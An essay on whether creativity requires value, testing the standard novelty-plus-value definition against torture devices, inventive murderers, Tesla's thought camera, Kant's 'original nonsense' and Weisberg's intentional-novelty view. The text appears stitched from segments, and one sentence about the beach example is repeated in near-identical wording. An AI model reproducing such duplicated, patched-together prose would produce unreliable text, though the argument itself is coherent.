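# Does Creativity Require Value? Judging Worthless, Harmful and Malevolent Inventions

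## What the value condition says and what is being judged

Most philosophers and psychologists who define creativity say that a creative thing must be both new and valuable. This is easy to apply to a vaccine or a suspension bridge, but much harder to apply to a new instrument of torture that works, an example philosophers keep returning to. In *Explicating ‘creativity’*, the philosopher Paisley Livingston describes a sadist who builds a device that inflicts pain in a new way and in greater amounts than anything before it. The device serves no good purpose. Livingston questions the assumption that it must have some good use or side effect, since nobody has shown that an effective means to an evil end is always an effective means to some good end too. This leaves the question of whether the device is creative if it has no hidden benefits.

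On the standard definition, something is creative only if it is both novel and valuable. The second requirement is the value condition, and if the torture device has no value, it is not creative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), psychologists accept this definition so widely that they call it the standard definition, though they word the value condition in different ways. Some require a product to be useful or effective, others worthwhile, fit, or appropriate to the task. The choice of word makes no difference for most products, but it determines whether the torture device counts as creative, because the device is clearly effective but not worthwhile. Pearson (2020) points out in *The Value of Malevolent Creativity* that defenders of the definition have typically had objective social value in mind, and on that reading the device is not creative.

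The novelty condition excludes things that are useful but that nobody calls creative, such as Pearson's example of a mass-produced kitchen knife. The value condition excludes what Kant, writing about artistic genius in 1790, called "original nonsense". A meaningless string of letters does not count as creative even if nobody has typed it before. This is the usual argument for the value condition, although the philosophers Hills and Bird (2018), in *Creativity Without Value*, reject it and doubt that Kant ever made it.

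Paul and Stokes point out in *Attributing Creativity* that psychologists also have a practical reason for requiring value. In an experiment, the researcher can set a problem, count an answer as valuable if it helps to solve the problem, and judge its novelty by comparing it with what the subject has done before. Both halves of the definition can then be checked. But in this sense an answer is valuable if it helps to solve the problem posed, even when the problem is how to torture someone.

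The novelty condition causes less trouble, though not every "first" counts. In 1961 the high jumper Valeriy Brumel became the first person to clear 2.23 metres, using the familiar straddle technique. Livingston sees great skill in this jump but no creativity. Richard Fosbury won the 1968 Olympic event without setting a world record, yet his jump is a standard example of a creative achievement because he used a new technique, turning his back to the bar. By the same test, a new torture device is novel in the relevant sense if it hurts people in a new way, but not if it is merely a bigger rack.

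The philosopher Margaret Boden calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. Being new to the maker is enough for creativity, so Debbie Brill, a Canadian who independently worked out a backward high jump about two years after Fosbury, was also creative.

### Product, process and person

People call products, processes and persons creative. Products include theories, performances and ideas that are never expressed, and a process is the way someone arrives at a product. Most definitions begin with the product and count processes and persons as creative to the extent that they produce creative products. But a judgment about one of the three doesn't settle the other two.

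Suppose the sadist got his device by accident. A wiring fault in an ordinary machine caused a new kind of pain, and he kept the machine. The product is exactly as new and as effective as before, but no idea went into it, and the accident gives nobody a reason to call him a creative man. Now suppose instead that he worked for a year, threw out half a dozen designs, borrowed a principle from some remote field, and saw the finished machine fall apart on first use. This product is no good to anybody, its maker included. The thinking behind it may still have been highly inventive. And if he works like this all the time, many people would call him creative, whatever they thought of the wreckage. (One good year might not be enough for that. On the view that Gaut and others defend, a creative person has to be disposed to act creatively when the occasion arises, and not merely able to.)

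Philosophers disagree about which of the three should come first. Hills and Bird begin with the person. They treat creativity as a trait that gives rise to creative acts and products, so a worthless product can be as creative as a good one. Pearson thinks this order is backwards, because a musician has to write creative songs before anyone calls her creative, and it does not follow that everything she writes afterwards is creative too. The first half of that objection seems weaker than the second. People also learn that a man is brave from the brave things he does, and bravery is still a trait. But creative people surely make some uncreative things, and anyone who starts from the person has to be able to identify them.

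### Making something on purpose

In the wiring-fault story, some philosophers would refuse to call even the product creative. Besides novelty and value, they require that somebody made the thing and did so on purpose. The philosopher Berys Gaut argues for the first part with natural examples. An intricate, unique snowflake and a striking sunset are both new and beautiful, but neither is creative, because no agent made it. To show that having an agent is not enough, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a snowboarder whose tracks happen to form a pleasing pattern when seen from high above. The pattern isn't creative, because the snowboarder made it without knowing. Gaut's own account requires more. As Paul and Stokes summarise it, the maker must act with purpose, understand the field, use judgement about when its rules apply, and evaluate the work along the way, knowing when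 to change course or stop.

Paul and Stokes go further and argue that every competent judgement that a product is creative includes an implicit claim about the process that made it. If someone calls a Jackson Pollock painting creative and a friend asks why, she will probably describe how Pollock worked, dripping and throwing paint onto a canvas on the floor while moving about on it. Similarly, someone who calls an arrangement of stones on a beach creative, and then learns that wind and waves put them there, can still find it attractive but has to take back "creative". The beach case seems to me more telling, since talk about Pollock's methods might only show that his methods are interesting.

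 The beach case is the more telling of the two, since talk about Pollock's methods might show only that his methods are interesting.

Only a few philosophers explicitly endorse the requirement, though more endorse it than any rival condition on the process. Psychologists who use the standard definition mostly leave it out, and Boden and the psychologist Rudolf Arnheim have called evolution or trees creative. The disagreement rarely matters for torture devices and other human inventions, and the requirement mainly serves to rule out lucky accidents.

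Livingston argues that a person can create something on purpose without valuing it. His example is another sadist, who cannot control his cravings and sees nothing good in them, yet deliberately finds clever new ways of satisfying them. This counters the argument that whoever makes something on purpose must value making it, so that every creative act has value at least for its maker. One could reply that the sadist at least wants to do it. That is true, but people also want vicious and self-defeating things, so saying that somebody wanted something is not the kind of praise that defenders of the value condition hoped to secure.

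### What "valuable" can mean

The device has no value in one sense but considerable value in others, so a judge has to know which sense applies.

Something has objective value if it is good in itself or for the world, regardless of what anyone wants. The torture device has none. Hills and Bird add that inventiveness does not make such a thing any better, and that using imagination to cause harm makes it worse.

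Something has attributive value if it is good of its kind. A poison can be good as a poison, and a device that causes terrible pain without killing the victim too soon is good as a torture device. To call it good in this sense is to judge it only by the standards for torture devices, not to recommend it.

Instrumental value is being an effective means to some end, good or bad. It is easy to confuse with being good of its kind because the two usually go together. But suppose a secret police force buys the device to get accurate information, and prisoners in agony say whatever will make the pain stop. The device is then an excellent instrument of torture but useless for the police's purpose. Instrumental value also depends on circumstances. Pearson gives the example of a screwdriver that matters only because it mends a bicycle. If a thief takes the bicycle, the screwdriver loses its value even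 though it hasn't changed. The torture device would likewise lose its value if the regime fell and the prisons emptied.

Epistemic value is the value of knowledge and understanding. A doctor who examined the survivors might learn something about how the body registers pain, and that knowledge would be worth having however it was gained. Hills and Bird count truth, knowledge and understanding as the objective value that scientific work can have. Keeping epistemic value separate helps here because something that does only harm can still teach somebody something.

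Judging an invention's value requires deciding whose point of view counts, as well as what kind of value matters. The torture device may satisfy the torturer, but it certainly does not satisfy the prisoner. Hills and Bird also distinguish between giving the maker what he wants and making his life go better. They doubt that a career spent perfecting methods of torment is good for anyone, however much the torturer enjoys it. Pearson separates the maker from the person who applies the word "creative", who may be a victim, a juror or a newspaper reader. The verdict "it was valuable, so it was creative" is not very informative unless we know whose point of view it reflects.

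### What a judge can do

A judge of the working device can deny that it is creative, treat its value as relative, look for another kind of value in it, or drop the value condition.

The philosopher David Novitz takes the first course. He holds that creative and destructive acts exclude each other, and would call the torturer's work "ingenious destructiveness" instead. Livingston replies that the sadist really does create something, and that the victim suffers without being literally destroyed. Gaut objects that denying the torturer's creativity fails to capture the feeling, which many people have even if they waver over it, that there is something creative about some evil acts. Withholding the word "creative" also achieves less than it seems to, because the inventive torturer still has a quality that the dull one lacks, and that quality looks very much like what the inventor of a new anaesthetic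 has.

To relativize value is to keep the value condition but specify whom a thing is valuable for or what it is valuable as. In their functional model, the psychologists David Cropley, James Kaufman and Arthur Cropley judge a novel product by whether it achieves its maker's purpose. Livingston's proposal is similar, and requires originality in devising an effective means to an end, whatever the end's moral quality. Gaut appeals to attributive value, which is being good as a thing of a certain kind. A new way of using blades and pulleys may be creative because it is good as a method of torture, without being good. On all these views, the working device can be creative.

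Pearson appeals to another kind of value. On this account, people call a thing creative because its striking originality arouses a particular sort of surprise in them, related to awe, wonder and curiosity. The feeling is positive, if not exactly pleasant. A device can therefore be dreadful on the whole and still have a little value for the person judging it, which is enough to meet the value condition.

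Hills and Bird drop the value condition. They judge creativity by whether the ideas were new, came from the imagination and were numerous, and whether their author was driven to carry them through. On their account, a device can be creative even if there is nothing good about it.

So Novitz disagrees with the others about the working device, while the others largely agree. A device that fails divides them more. Hills and Bird can still call it creative, but a judge who requires effective means can do so only if some part of it worked.

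Doubt about the value condition predates the current literature. In a 1954 essay that Livingston quotes, the psychotherapist Carl Rogers imagined one man discovering a way of relieving pain and another devising "a new and more subtle form of torture for political prisoners", and wrote that both seemed creative to him. His definition has no value condition. The RSA (2014), a British society for the arts and social improvement, quotes it in a discussion of the essay. Rogers defines the creative process as "the emergence in action of a novel relational product", which grows out of a unique individual and the materials, events, people and circumstances of that person's life. He thought that people create mainly because it satisfies them, and that trying to sort their purposes into good and bad is futile.

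Rogers did care whether creativity does harm, but he treated that as a separate question about the person. He thought that the more people have what he called openness to experience, the ability to take in their own experience without defensiveness, the surer we can be that what they create will be constructive. This psychological claim could turn out to be false. A torturer who was perfectly open to experience would count against it, but not against Rogers's definition of creativity.

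## Testing the condition against worthless, failed and evil inventions

The sadist's torture device works, so a judge who counts effectiveness as value can call it creative and still keep the value condition. This defence doesn't cover false theories or inventions that could never have worked. Hills and Bird use such failures, along with evil inventions that work, to argue against the condition. In a companion paper, *Against Creativity* (2018), they add that being more creative is often at odds with producing anything worthwhile.

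They read the standard definition as a claim about people: a creative person has a disposition to come up with new ideas that are valuable or lead to valuable things. A disposition is a tendency that appears in the right conditions, as a glass's fragility does when somebody drops it. Their arguments therefore concern the creative person first, and anyone judging an invention has to ask how far each argument applies to the invention itself.

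### Things with no objective value

The argument from objective value runs as follows.

1. If creativity is a disposition to produce things of objective value, nobody can be creative and yet disposed to produce only things that have none.
2. An inventive murderer is creative, and the methods he is disposed to produce have no objective value.
3. So creativity is not a disposition to produce things of objective value.

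The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Hills and Bird imagine a serial killer who keeps finding ingenious ways to murder people, and they see no contradiction in calling him creative. They don't think the word is praise here, or that his ingenuity contains some good that the harm outweighs. History has real cases of inventions that made the world worse. In the winter of 1793–94, Jean-Baptiste Carrier, the French revolutionary government's envoy in Nantes, had prisoners drowned in large numbers by a method someone had to think up. His men packed them into boats, took the boats out onto the Loire and sank them.

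A defender of the value condition might answer that people use the word ironically in such cases. "Creative accounting", one of the examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is usually a polite way of mocking fraud, and perhaps "creative murderer" is ironic too. The entry also quotes Thomas De Quincey's satirical essay of 1827, which calls for design, grouping, and light and shade in a murder and ranks one killer with Michelangelo. De Quincey was certainly joking, but the joke lies in applauding murder as a fine art. Without the applause, the essay still implies that some murders are more ingeniously planned than others, and a detective could say that seriously.

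Defenders of the value condition could also restrict it to the arts and sciences, where creativity looks more like a good quality. Hills and Bird reply that some scientific ideas were creative but worthless, such as Nikola Tesla's thought camera. Brainard, in *What is Creativity?*, quotes the 1933 interview in which Tesla explained it. Tesla was convinced that an image formed in thought must, by reflex, produce a matching image on the retina. If the retina were properly lit, the image could be photographed and projected on a screen, and "our minds would then, indeed, be like open books." The retina does not do this, so nobody could have built the camera, and the proposal led to no important technology. Brainard believes that Tesla still gained a little understanding from the idea, but she has no doubt that it is creative, so one need not already agree with Hills and Bird to accept it as an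 example of creativity.

The mathematical failures Hills and Bird cite are less clear examples of creativity without value. In 1733 Girolamo Saccheri published several attempts to prove Euclid's fifth postulate, the one about parallel lines, from the others, which cannot be done. Hills and Bird note that historians recognise his creativity although his contemporaries ignored the work and nothing came of it. But Saccheri worked by supposing the postulate false and deriving the consequences, many of which are theorems of the non-Euclidean geometry that others worked out a century later. Hills and Bird count truth as a kind of objective value in science, so his book had some value even though it failed to prove the postulate.

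The same goes for Gottlob Frege, who tried to derive the truths of mathematics from logic in his *Grundgesetze* (1893 and 1903), but whose system was inconsistent. Hills and Bird admit that the failure had good effects, above all on Bertrand Russell, so they ask what we would say if Frege had never published. They answer that he would still have been creative in writing the book, which seems right. But their thought experiment removes only the book's influence, not whatever was sound in the manuscript, and logicians have since shown that much of the arithmetic survives once a consistent principle replaces the faulty axiom. Tesla's camera is a better example of something with no scientific worth.

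The choice of example matters because a disposition to produce value can sometimes fail, just as a good goalkeeper sometimes lets in goals. Tesla also did productive work on alternating current, so one absurd camera does not show that he lacked this disposition. The camera does count against the claim that creative products must be valuable, provided that one agrees with Brainard and calls the idea itself creative. The murderer also counts against the claim that creative people are disposed to produce value, because everything his ingenuity yields is bad, not just an occasional failure. His methods may still be excellent as methods of murder, so his case rules out a requirement of objective value but leaves open whether a creative thing must be good of its kind. Hills and Bird deny that requirement too.

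### Seeing that something is creative before judging its worth

Their next argument is about how people recognise creativity.

1. If a thing had to be valuable in order to be creative, nobody could recognise it as creative without assessing its value.
2. People do recognise creative things without assessing their value.
3. So a creative thing need not be valuable.

The main example is the Britannia Bridge of 1850, which carried a railway across the Menai Strait between Anglesey and the Welsh mainland. Ships needed wide gaps between the piers, and the bridge had to be strong enough for locomotives and freight. Robert Stephenson built it from two rectangular tubes of wrought iron, which raised the longest span in that material from about 10 metres to 140. (Hills and Bird mistakenly credit his father, George.) According to Hills and Bird, we can see how creative this was without knowing whether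 the bridge was handsome, whether Anglesey gained from having a railway, or even whether long iron spans are better than short ones.

The first premise is false as stated. People often recognise a thing by its signs without checking that it meets every condition for being that thing. A jeweller identifies a gold ring by its hallmark, but the ring still has to be gold. Similarly, someone might see a bold design, assume it has value, and call it creative. To rule this out, Hills and Bird need a case in which people still call a thing creative after learning that it is worthless.

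Their bridge can supply one, at least for some kinds of worth. People take back the word "creative" for the stones on the beach once they learn that nobody arranged them. But if a historian proved that the railway brought Anglesey nothing but harm, hardly anyone would take back the word for Stephenson's tubes. This difference is much better evidence than their early use of the word.

The bridge did stand up, though, and the tubes solved Stephenson's problem, which is what many psychologists mean by "effective". So the example separates creativity from beauty and public benefit but not from effectiveness. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machines separate it from effectiveness too. Several of his designs have wings for a man to flap with his own arms and legs, but human muscles are too weak to fly that way. Most people who look at the drawings see the inventiveness in them straight away, and they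 don't change their minds when they hear that the machines would never have left the ground.

Hills and Bird also mention Arseny Avraamov, an avant-garde composer who wrote microtonal pieces, made sounds by drawing on the soundtrack of a film, and composed a symphony for factory sirens. They are unsure whether the works are any good and suspect, from their later neglect, that they were a dead end, but they have no doubt that Avraamov was creative. His case is weaker evidence than Leonardo's, because works of uncertain value may still have some.

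Of all their arguments, this one applies most directly to products, since the bridge or the drawing is what strikes people as creative. But Hills and Bird say that to make the judgement we need to know how imaginative, novel and fertile Stephenson's ideas were and how strongly he was driven to realise them. Those are facts about Stephenson and how he worked. We can tell from the bridge alone that its design departed from earlier bridges, but not how many other ideas Stephenson had or whether he copied the tubes from someone else. A judge who follows their method can settle whether a design is creative before asking whether it is any good, but will need some account of how the designer arrived at it.

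### One imagination, good and bad results

The argument from a single disposition relies on inventive people with mixed records. The astronomer William Herschel, for example, discovered Uranus and infrared radiation, but he also believed, without evidence, that the Moon was rather like the English countryside and that the Sun had a cool, inhabited surface.

1. The same traits, above all a powerful imagination, gave Herschel both his discoveries and his worthless theories.
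2. If creativity is by definition a disposition to produce value, then either Herschel had two dispositions, or he had one that counts as creativity only when it succeeds.
3. It is psychologically unrealistic to credit him with two.
4. If the one disposition counted only when it succeeded, "a creative but worthless idea" would sound like a contradiction, and it doesn't.
5. So creativity is one disposition, and its products can be valuable or worthless.

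Uranus is an awkward example for the first premise. Herschel found the planet while surveying the sky with a telescope he had built, and at first he thought it was a comet, so patience and good equipment seem to explain the discovery better than imagination. Infrared radiation fits better. Herschel was measuring the heat of the different colours in a spectrum when he put a thermometer just beyond the red end, where there was no visible light, and found that the temperature rose. Tesla fits best, because his alternating-current work and the death ray that Hills and Bird also mention both look like the work of one restless inventor.

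The second premise leaves out the possibility that a single disposition can aim at something and sometimes miss it. A goalkeeper has one skill, which aims at stopping the ball and sometimes fails. We don't explain the goals he lets in by giving him a second disposition or by saying that his skill switches off. A defender of the value condition can say the same of Herschel, whose creativity aimed at true theories and missed. Hills and Bird report a similar view, held by the philosopher James Grant. He agrees with them that creative people need not produce anything valuable, but he requires that it be reasonable for them to think that their ideas would be valuable or achieve something. On his view, a worthless theory can be a creative person's reasonable mistake. The goalkeeper comparison helps less with the inventive murderer, who isn't trying to produce anything of objective value.

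This argument is only about persons. It gives good reason to think that a single trait produced both the good and the bad ideas. The conclusion that the inhabited Sun was a creative idea also requires the premise that whatever a creative trait produces is itself creative. Hills and Bird hold this premise, and Pearson attacks it.

### Whether the label passes from the maker to the work

Pearson's objection that Hills and Bird have the order backwards is weak by itself, since we also learn that people are brave from their brave deeds. His stronger objection is that even if a maker has earned the word "creative", it doesn't automatically apply to everything else that comes from the same abilities. On his view, Herschel counts as creative because of his good work, but that doesn't make his views about the Sun creative.

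Pearson explicitly includes things made with the very abilities that earned the maker the name "creative", and he is surely right that the label doesn't transfer automatically to these. An inventive composer can put all her gifts and effort into a piece and still produce another string quartet like the last. His objection would be easy to answer if it covered only things like a creative person's shopping list, which Hills and Bird never call creative because it doesn't draw on the trait.

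Removing the maker's name from the work tests how far the objection reaches. A reader who has never heard of Tesla will very likely call the thought camera he described in 1933 a creative idea, and a mad one. That reader doesn't know about the alternating-current work, so it can't have influenced the judgment. Many educated people of Herschel's century believed that other worlds had inhabitants, so an anonymous pamphlet extending the belief to the Sun might seem only a little inventive. If we are inclined to call Herschel's theory highly creative, some of the credit probably comes from his name. Pearson's reply therefore weakens the Herschel example but not the Tesla example.

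The disagreement is also more about reasons than about verdicts. Pearson's account requires that people find a product original and justifiably believe that somebody made it on purpose and without copying. A worthless invention can meet both requirements, and he says that a foiled terrorist plot can too. The second requirement concerns how the product came about, so his view is less purely about products than his criticism of Hills and Bird suggests.

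Brainard argues that both sides start in the wrong place. She argues against beginning with products by describing a canvas covered in beautiful splashes and swirls. If Jackson Pollock painted it on purpose, people may call it creative, but if it is a cloth that a muralist left on the floor to catch drips, they probably won't. The two cases differ in the process that produced the canvas.

Brainard argues against starting with creative persons by imagining Ted, a teenager who spends his free time passively watching short videos. One day he thinks of an original joke, makes props, recruits a sibling to act, edits the film and posts it. He then goes back to just watching videos for good. Ted did one creative thing without being a creative person. Hills and Bird could answer that something may be masking his disposition, as an injury masks a footballer's skill or depression stifles an artist.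 Brainard replies that this may be true of some Teds, but Hills and Bird would have to show that it must be true of all of them. She sees no independent reason to believe that.

If she is right, a judge can't infer that a worthless invention is creative from its inventor's creativity, and an inventor's dull record doesn't count against the invention. The judge should look at how this particular invention came about, and for that purpose the argument from a single disposition still has some force. Tesla had already done the thinking before anyone could have tested the thought camera, and it is hard to see how the test's result could make that thinking less inventive.

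### The argument from original nonsense

On the other side, the argument that supporters of the value condition cite most often has only a few steps.

1. Something can be original and yet be nonsense.
2. Original nonsense is not creative.
3. So originality is not enough for creativity.
4. So a creative thing must also have value.

Hills and Bird quote a 2016 version by Dustin Stokes, who argues from Kant's remark about original nonsense that a creative thing must have some value for its maker or in the context where it was made. They accept, for argument's sake, that the remark shows originality isn't enough for creativity, but point out that it doesn't follow that value is what's missing. If flour isn't enough to make bread, it does not follow that the missing ingredient is salt. Nonsense lacks several things besides value, and any of them might be what creativity needs. A defender of the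 value requirement can still say that lack of value best explains why nonsense isn't creative. Testing that explanation requires asking whether the nonsense has any content.

A product with no content, like the meaningless string of letters in the usual example, does seem uncreative. Hills and Bird explain this without appealing to value, by arguing that imagination played no part in producing it. Most theorists of imagination hold that imagining is always imagining something, so where there is no content, nothing was imagined.

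This explanation has trouble with fugues, which are creative but have no obvious subject matter either. Hills and Bird could say that the composer imagines the sounds, and that the sounds are the content. But then somebody who pictures the letters "qxvvt" before typing them has imagined something too. Hills and Bird say they take a liberal view of the forms imagination can take, and the more liberal the view, the more strings of letters meet the condition. They could accept this and say that such a string involves a trace of creativity too small to mention.

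Pearson has a different objection to the letters, which is that they are not original in the sense that matters. A madman's ramblings are probably unique, as every fingerprint is, but Pearson distinguishes a new instance of something from a new type of thing. People who hear gibberish immediately classify it as gibberish, whereas something really original is briefly hard to classify. This distinction excludes the letters whether or not anybody imagined them. It also leads to a sensible conclusion about Hugo Ball, the Dada poet who recited verses made of invented syllables in Zurich in 1916. The syllables meant nothing, but reciting them as poetry was a new type of thing then and would not be one now.

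A bored child's story in which it rains elbows and the elbows hold an election is nonsense, but it has content and is at least slightly creative. Hills and Bird therefore doubt the argument's second step when the nonsense has content. They distinguish minimal creativity, which nearly everyone has, from the substantial kind we mean when we call someone "creative" without qualification. Even linguists, they note, use "creativity" for the ordinary ability to produce sentences that nobody has said before. On their view, the child's story falls short of substantial creativity because its ideas are too few or not imaginative enough, and the story's worth is irrelevant.

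The defender might reply that the elbows are funny and so have a little value. That is plausible, and it saves the value condition from the example, but a condition that admits the child's story no longer excludes original nonsense, which was the reason for adopting it. The need to exclude nonsense gives even less reason to exclude failed inventions. Tesla's camera was based on a mistake about the retina, but it was not nonsense, because anyone can follow how it was supposed to work.

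### Kant on genius and taste

The phrase "original nonsense" comes from Kant's *Critique of Judgement*, where he explains how anyone can make beautiful art. He thinks art needs rules of some kind, but that no rule one could write down would tell a person how to make something beautiful. He concludes that nature supplies the rule through the inborn talent of certain artists, which he calls genius. Because genius doesn't follow a rule, its first property must be originality. The next sentence is disputed. In J. H. Bernard's translation, genius "also can produce original nonsense", and so its products must be models that serve others as a standard of judgement. In the version that Hills and Bird quote, Kant says only that "there can also be original nonsense". The German allows both readings, but the second is more natural.

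Most people who cite the passage read it as a two-part definition, in which genius produces work that is both original and exemplary. Hills and Bird think this conflicts with Kant's later remarks on taste, his name for the ability to judge beauty. He calls taste the discipline of genius, says it clips the wings of genius, and thinks genius should give way when the two conflict in a work. This would be odd if genius already guaranteed good results. Hills and Bird take Kant to mean that beautiful art needs genius, but that genius alone may produce nonsense, and that its products become exemplary when taste guides it. Kant would then agree with them that creativity tends to produce valuable work only when the creator has good models to learn from and the judgement to tell good ideas from bad.

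Other passages also support the view that taste is not part of genius. Kant writes that genius can only "furnish rich material" for beautiful art, and that giving the material its form takes a trained talent. He mocks shallow people who hope to pass for geniuses by throwing off all rules, as if a rider looked better on a wild horse than on a trained one. He also says that some would-be works of art show genius without taste, which would be impossible if taste were part of genius.

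The traditional reading also has considerable support. The sentence about nonsense belongs to a list of the properties of genius, in which exemplary products come second, after originality. Kant also says that originality is an essential element of genius but not the only one. He later defines genius as "the exemplary originality of a subject's natural endowment" (translation from the University of Houston's *Kant ABQ Chapter 31 Key Selections*), which plainly makes being exemplary part of the definition. Vidmar Jovanović (2020), in *A New Look at Kant's Genius*, adds a passage in which Kant says that genius consists both in finding ideas and in hitting on the right expression for them. Someone who can do both has more than raw material. She also asks how genius could give the rule to art if it did not include the judgement that shapes the work.

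The main difficulty for this reading is that Kant says artists are born with genius but have to practise and correct their taste over many laborious attempts. Vidmar Jovanović answers that one component of the inborn gift is the capacity to develop taste. An artist can be born with this capacity and still need years of work, and the example of earlier artists, to develop it. This explains the passages on training but fits less well with the remark that genius must give way to taste, since a capacity for taste would hardly need taste to overrule it. She claims only that her interpretation is less vulnerable to that remark than others are.

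Clewis (2024), in *Genius, Thick and Thin*, concludes that Kant used both a thin conception of genius, on which taste constrains it from outside, and a thick one, on which taste is part of it. Both appear in his early thoughts on the subject, and the tension arose because he kept both in the published book. If so, Hills and Bird are right that the famous sentence can't settle the matter, but they go too far in saying that the argument is not in Kant at all, because the thick conception comes close to it.

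Even the thick conception would not help the value condition much with inventions. Being exemplary is harder than being useful, because most useful things never become a standard by which others judge. Kant also restricts genius to beautiful art. He denies it to Newton because Newton could show others every step of his reasoning, so that anyone can learn the *Principia*, whereas Homer could not have explained how his ideas came together. Kant does not mean this as an insult, and thinks science has the advantage of always being able to advance. But anyone who defines creativity by his account of genius has to say that neither Newton nor Stephenson's bridge counts as creative.

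## Defining creativity without value

Anyone who drops the value condition still has to explain why a new string of random letters isn't creative. The replacement condition should exclude such strings, include inventive failures such as Tesla's thought camera, and sensibly classify lucky accidents such as the wiring fault that gave the sadist a new kind of pain.

### Many imaginative ideas, carried through

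Hills and Bird define creativity as a disposition with four parts. A creative person has many ideas, the ideas are new, they come from the imagination, and the person has the drive to finish them. The parts have to work together, so someone who has good ideas only when she can't be bothered to pursue them, and energy only when she has no ideas, isn't creative on this account.

Hills and Bird's account implies that gibberish isn't creative because it lacks imagination, rather than because it lacks value. They understand imagination as a search through possibilities, and monkeys hitting typewriter keys are not searching for anything. An invention can fail and still be creative. Hills and Bird imagine a torturer whose variation on the rack kills its victims too quickly. It is bad even as a rack, but the torturer still had to think of it. A work can also be creative if its maker dislikes it.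 Brahms burned many of his compositions, but his dissatisfaction doesn't show that he wrote them without creativity.

The drive to finish makes better sense as a requirement that the maker work out the idea, as Leonardo did when he drew his wings in detail. If it required a working machine, effectiveness would again be a condition of creativity, and Tesla's camera would not count as creative because he never built it.

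In a passage that Brainard quotes, Hills and Bird write that a new and even valuable object is not a creative product if it resulted from "a mere accident". That rules out the wiring fault, but many famous accidents also involved deliberate work. Charles Goodyear spent years mixing rubber with whatever he could find, including cream cheese, to stop it melting in summer and cracking in winter. According to the usual story, in 1839 he let a mixture of rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove, and it charred instead of melting. He then worked for several more years to find the right heat and proportions. Goodyear had plenty of ideas and enormous drive, but it is doubtful that he used much imagination, and both Gaut and Novitz regard his trial and error as too mechanical to be properly creative. Hills and Bird give no rule for how far a surplus of one ingredient makes up for a shortage of another,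 so a judge who follows them has to decide Goodyear's case by intuition.

The requirement of fertility, or having many ideas, is a more serious problem, because Ted, a teenager in Brainard's example who made one funny video, did something creative without being a creative person. Brainard doubts that every such case can be explained by a masked talent, or by a disposition that the person acquires for a day and then loses. The second explanation is also weak because a disposition that lasts only as long as the one act it is supposed to explain adds nothing to the description of that act.

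Brainard gives the story a second ending, in which Ted enjoys the work so much that he starts making several videos a week and becomes a creative person. The first video is the same in both endings, so it would be odd if its creativity depended on what Ted did the following month. The useful part of Hills and Bird's definition for judging a single invention is therefore that somebody imagined something new and saw it through. Having many ideas matters more when judging a career.

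### Novelty on purpose

In 2015 the psychologist Robert Weisberg proposed a shorter definition, under which a product is creative if it is new and somebody made it intentionally, whatever its value.

His main reason is that judgments of value change. *Criterial Problems in Creative Cognition Research* retells his example of two painters. Vincent van Gogh died poor and little known in 1890 and is now a standard example of creative genius. Ernest Meissonier, who painted small, minutely detailed scenes of Napoleon and his armies, won prizes and grand commissions in his lifetime, but by the middle of the twentieth century hardly anybody cared about him. If creativity requires value, van Gogh's creativity seems to have grown after his death while Meissonier's shrank, though neither man painted anything more. *Why the Standard Definition of Creativity Fails to Capture the Creative Act* (Abraham,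 2023) quotes the conclusion of Weisberg and his co-authors that judgments based on the standard definition "will be unreliable".

A defender of the value condition can answer that van Gogh's paintings were good all along and the public of 1890 was wrong. That saves the definition but doesn't help a psychologist who has to classify paintings now and can't know which of today's critics will turn out to be wrong. A better answer is that the condition is usually weaker than the example suggests. *On the Usefulness of “Value” in the Definition of Creativity* (2018), a commentary on Weisberg's proposal in the *Creativity Research Journal*, describes the traditional requirement as non-trivial value to some group of people. Van Gogh met it while he was alive, since the critic Albert Aurier praised him in print in January 1890, and Meissonier has never quite stopped meeting it. Changes of taste affect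 how the two men are ranked much more than whether they count as creative.

Judgments of novelty can also change when a historian finds a predecessor. But a dated document settles that question, which no document can do for whether Meissonier was a good painter.

Weisberg's definition excludes the monkeys, who intend nothing, but not a person who types nonsense on purpose. *Criterial Problems in Creative Cognition Research* illustrates this with Boden's sentence about thirty-three blind purple-spotted giant hedgehogs living in the Tower of London. By Weisberg's standard, anyone who deliberately makes up such a sentence has produced something creative, as Weisberg acknowledges. This is a weak objection to the definition, because somebody imagined the hedgehogs and they are mildly funny. The same paper gives a stronger example from the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick, in which a person asked for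 the sum of 12 and 12 answers 7,363,474. If a pupil gives this answer deliberately, because nobody else will, it is new and intended but not creative.

The 2018 commentary advises researchers against two of Weisberg's recommendations. The first is to call any intentional novelty creative "regardless of whether it is ever of value to anyone". The second is to measure how creative such a product is purely by its statistical novelty, or rarity. The pupil's answer shows why the measure is harder to accept than the definition. A researcher could accept the answer as very slightly creative and measure degrees of creativity some other way. But if rarity is the only measure, 7,363,474 is more creative than nearly everything else that pupils write.

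Failed inventions pass Weisberg's test, since Tesla certainly meant to devise a thought camera. Whether accidental inventions pass depends on what "intentionally" covers. The sadist did not intend the wiring fault, so his machine fails. Goodyear intended to make stable rubber but did not intend to drop it on the stove, so the result was intentional in one respect and accidental in another. Abraham also asks whether the intention has to be conscious. She quotes an 1878 letter in which Tchaikovsky says that the germ of a composition comes to him "suddenly and unexpectedly". Presumably he intended to write the symphony even if he did not intend to have that theme at that moment, and a workable definition would have to accept the intention to write it as enough.

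Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity in the Age of AI*, cite advances in generative AI to argue that intentional agency should not be a general condition of creativity, though it stays relevant in particular contexts. If they are right, Weisberg's definition is left with only novelty and cannot exclude gibberish, which the standard definition can still do by requiring value.

Ordinary usage gives Weisberg's definition some support. *From Explicit to Implicit Theories of Creativity and Back* (Weisberg, Pichot and colleagues, 2021) reports three studies in which a total of 983 people judged creativity in short scenarios. Novelty and intention both mattered to the participants, while the role of value was doubtful. The overall pattern favours Weisberg's definition, but the specific predictions drawn from that definition failed. The studies also concern how people use a word, and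 a psychologist choosing a measure may have good reason to depart from ordinary usage.

### Making the unlikely likely

*Improbable Creativity* (Dorin and Korb, 2009) defines creativity without reference to value or intention. The definition relies on frameworks, which are procedures that produce results partly by chance, such as a style of painting, a physical theory, a random number generator or biological evolution. Creativity is the introduction and use of a framework that makes certain results likely, or at least much more likely than they were under earlier frameworks.

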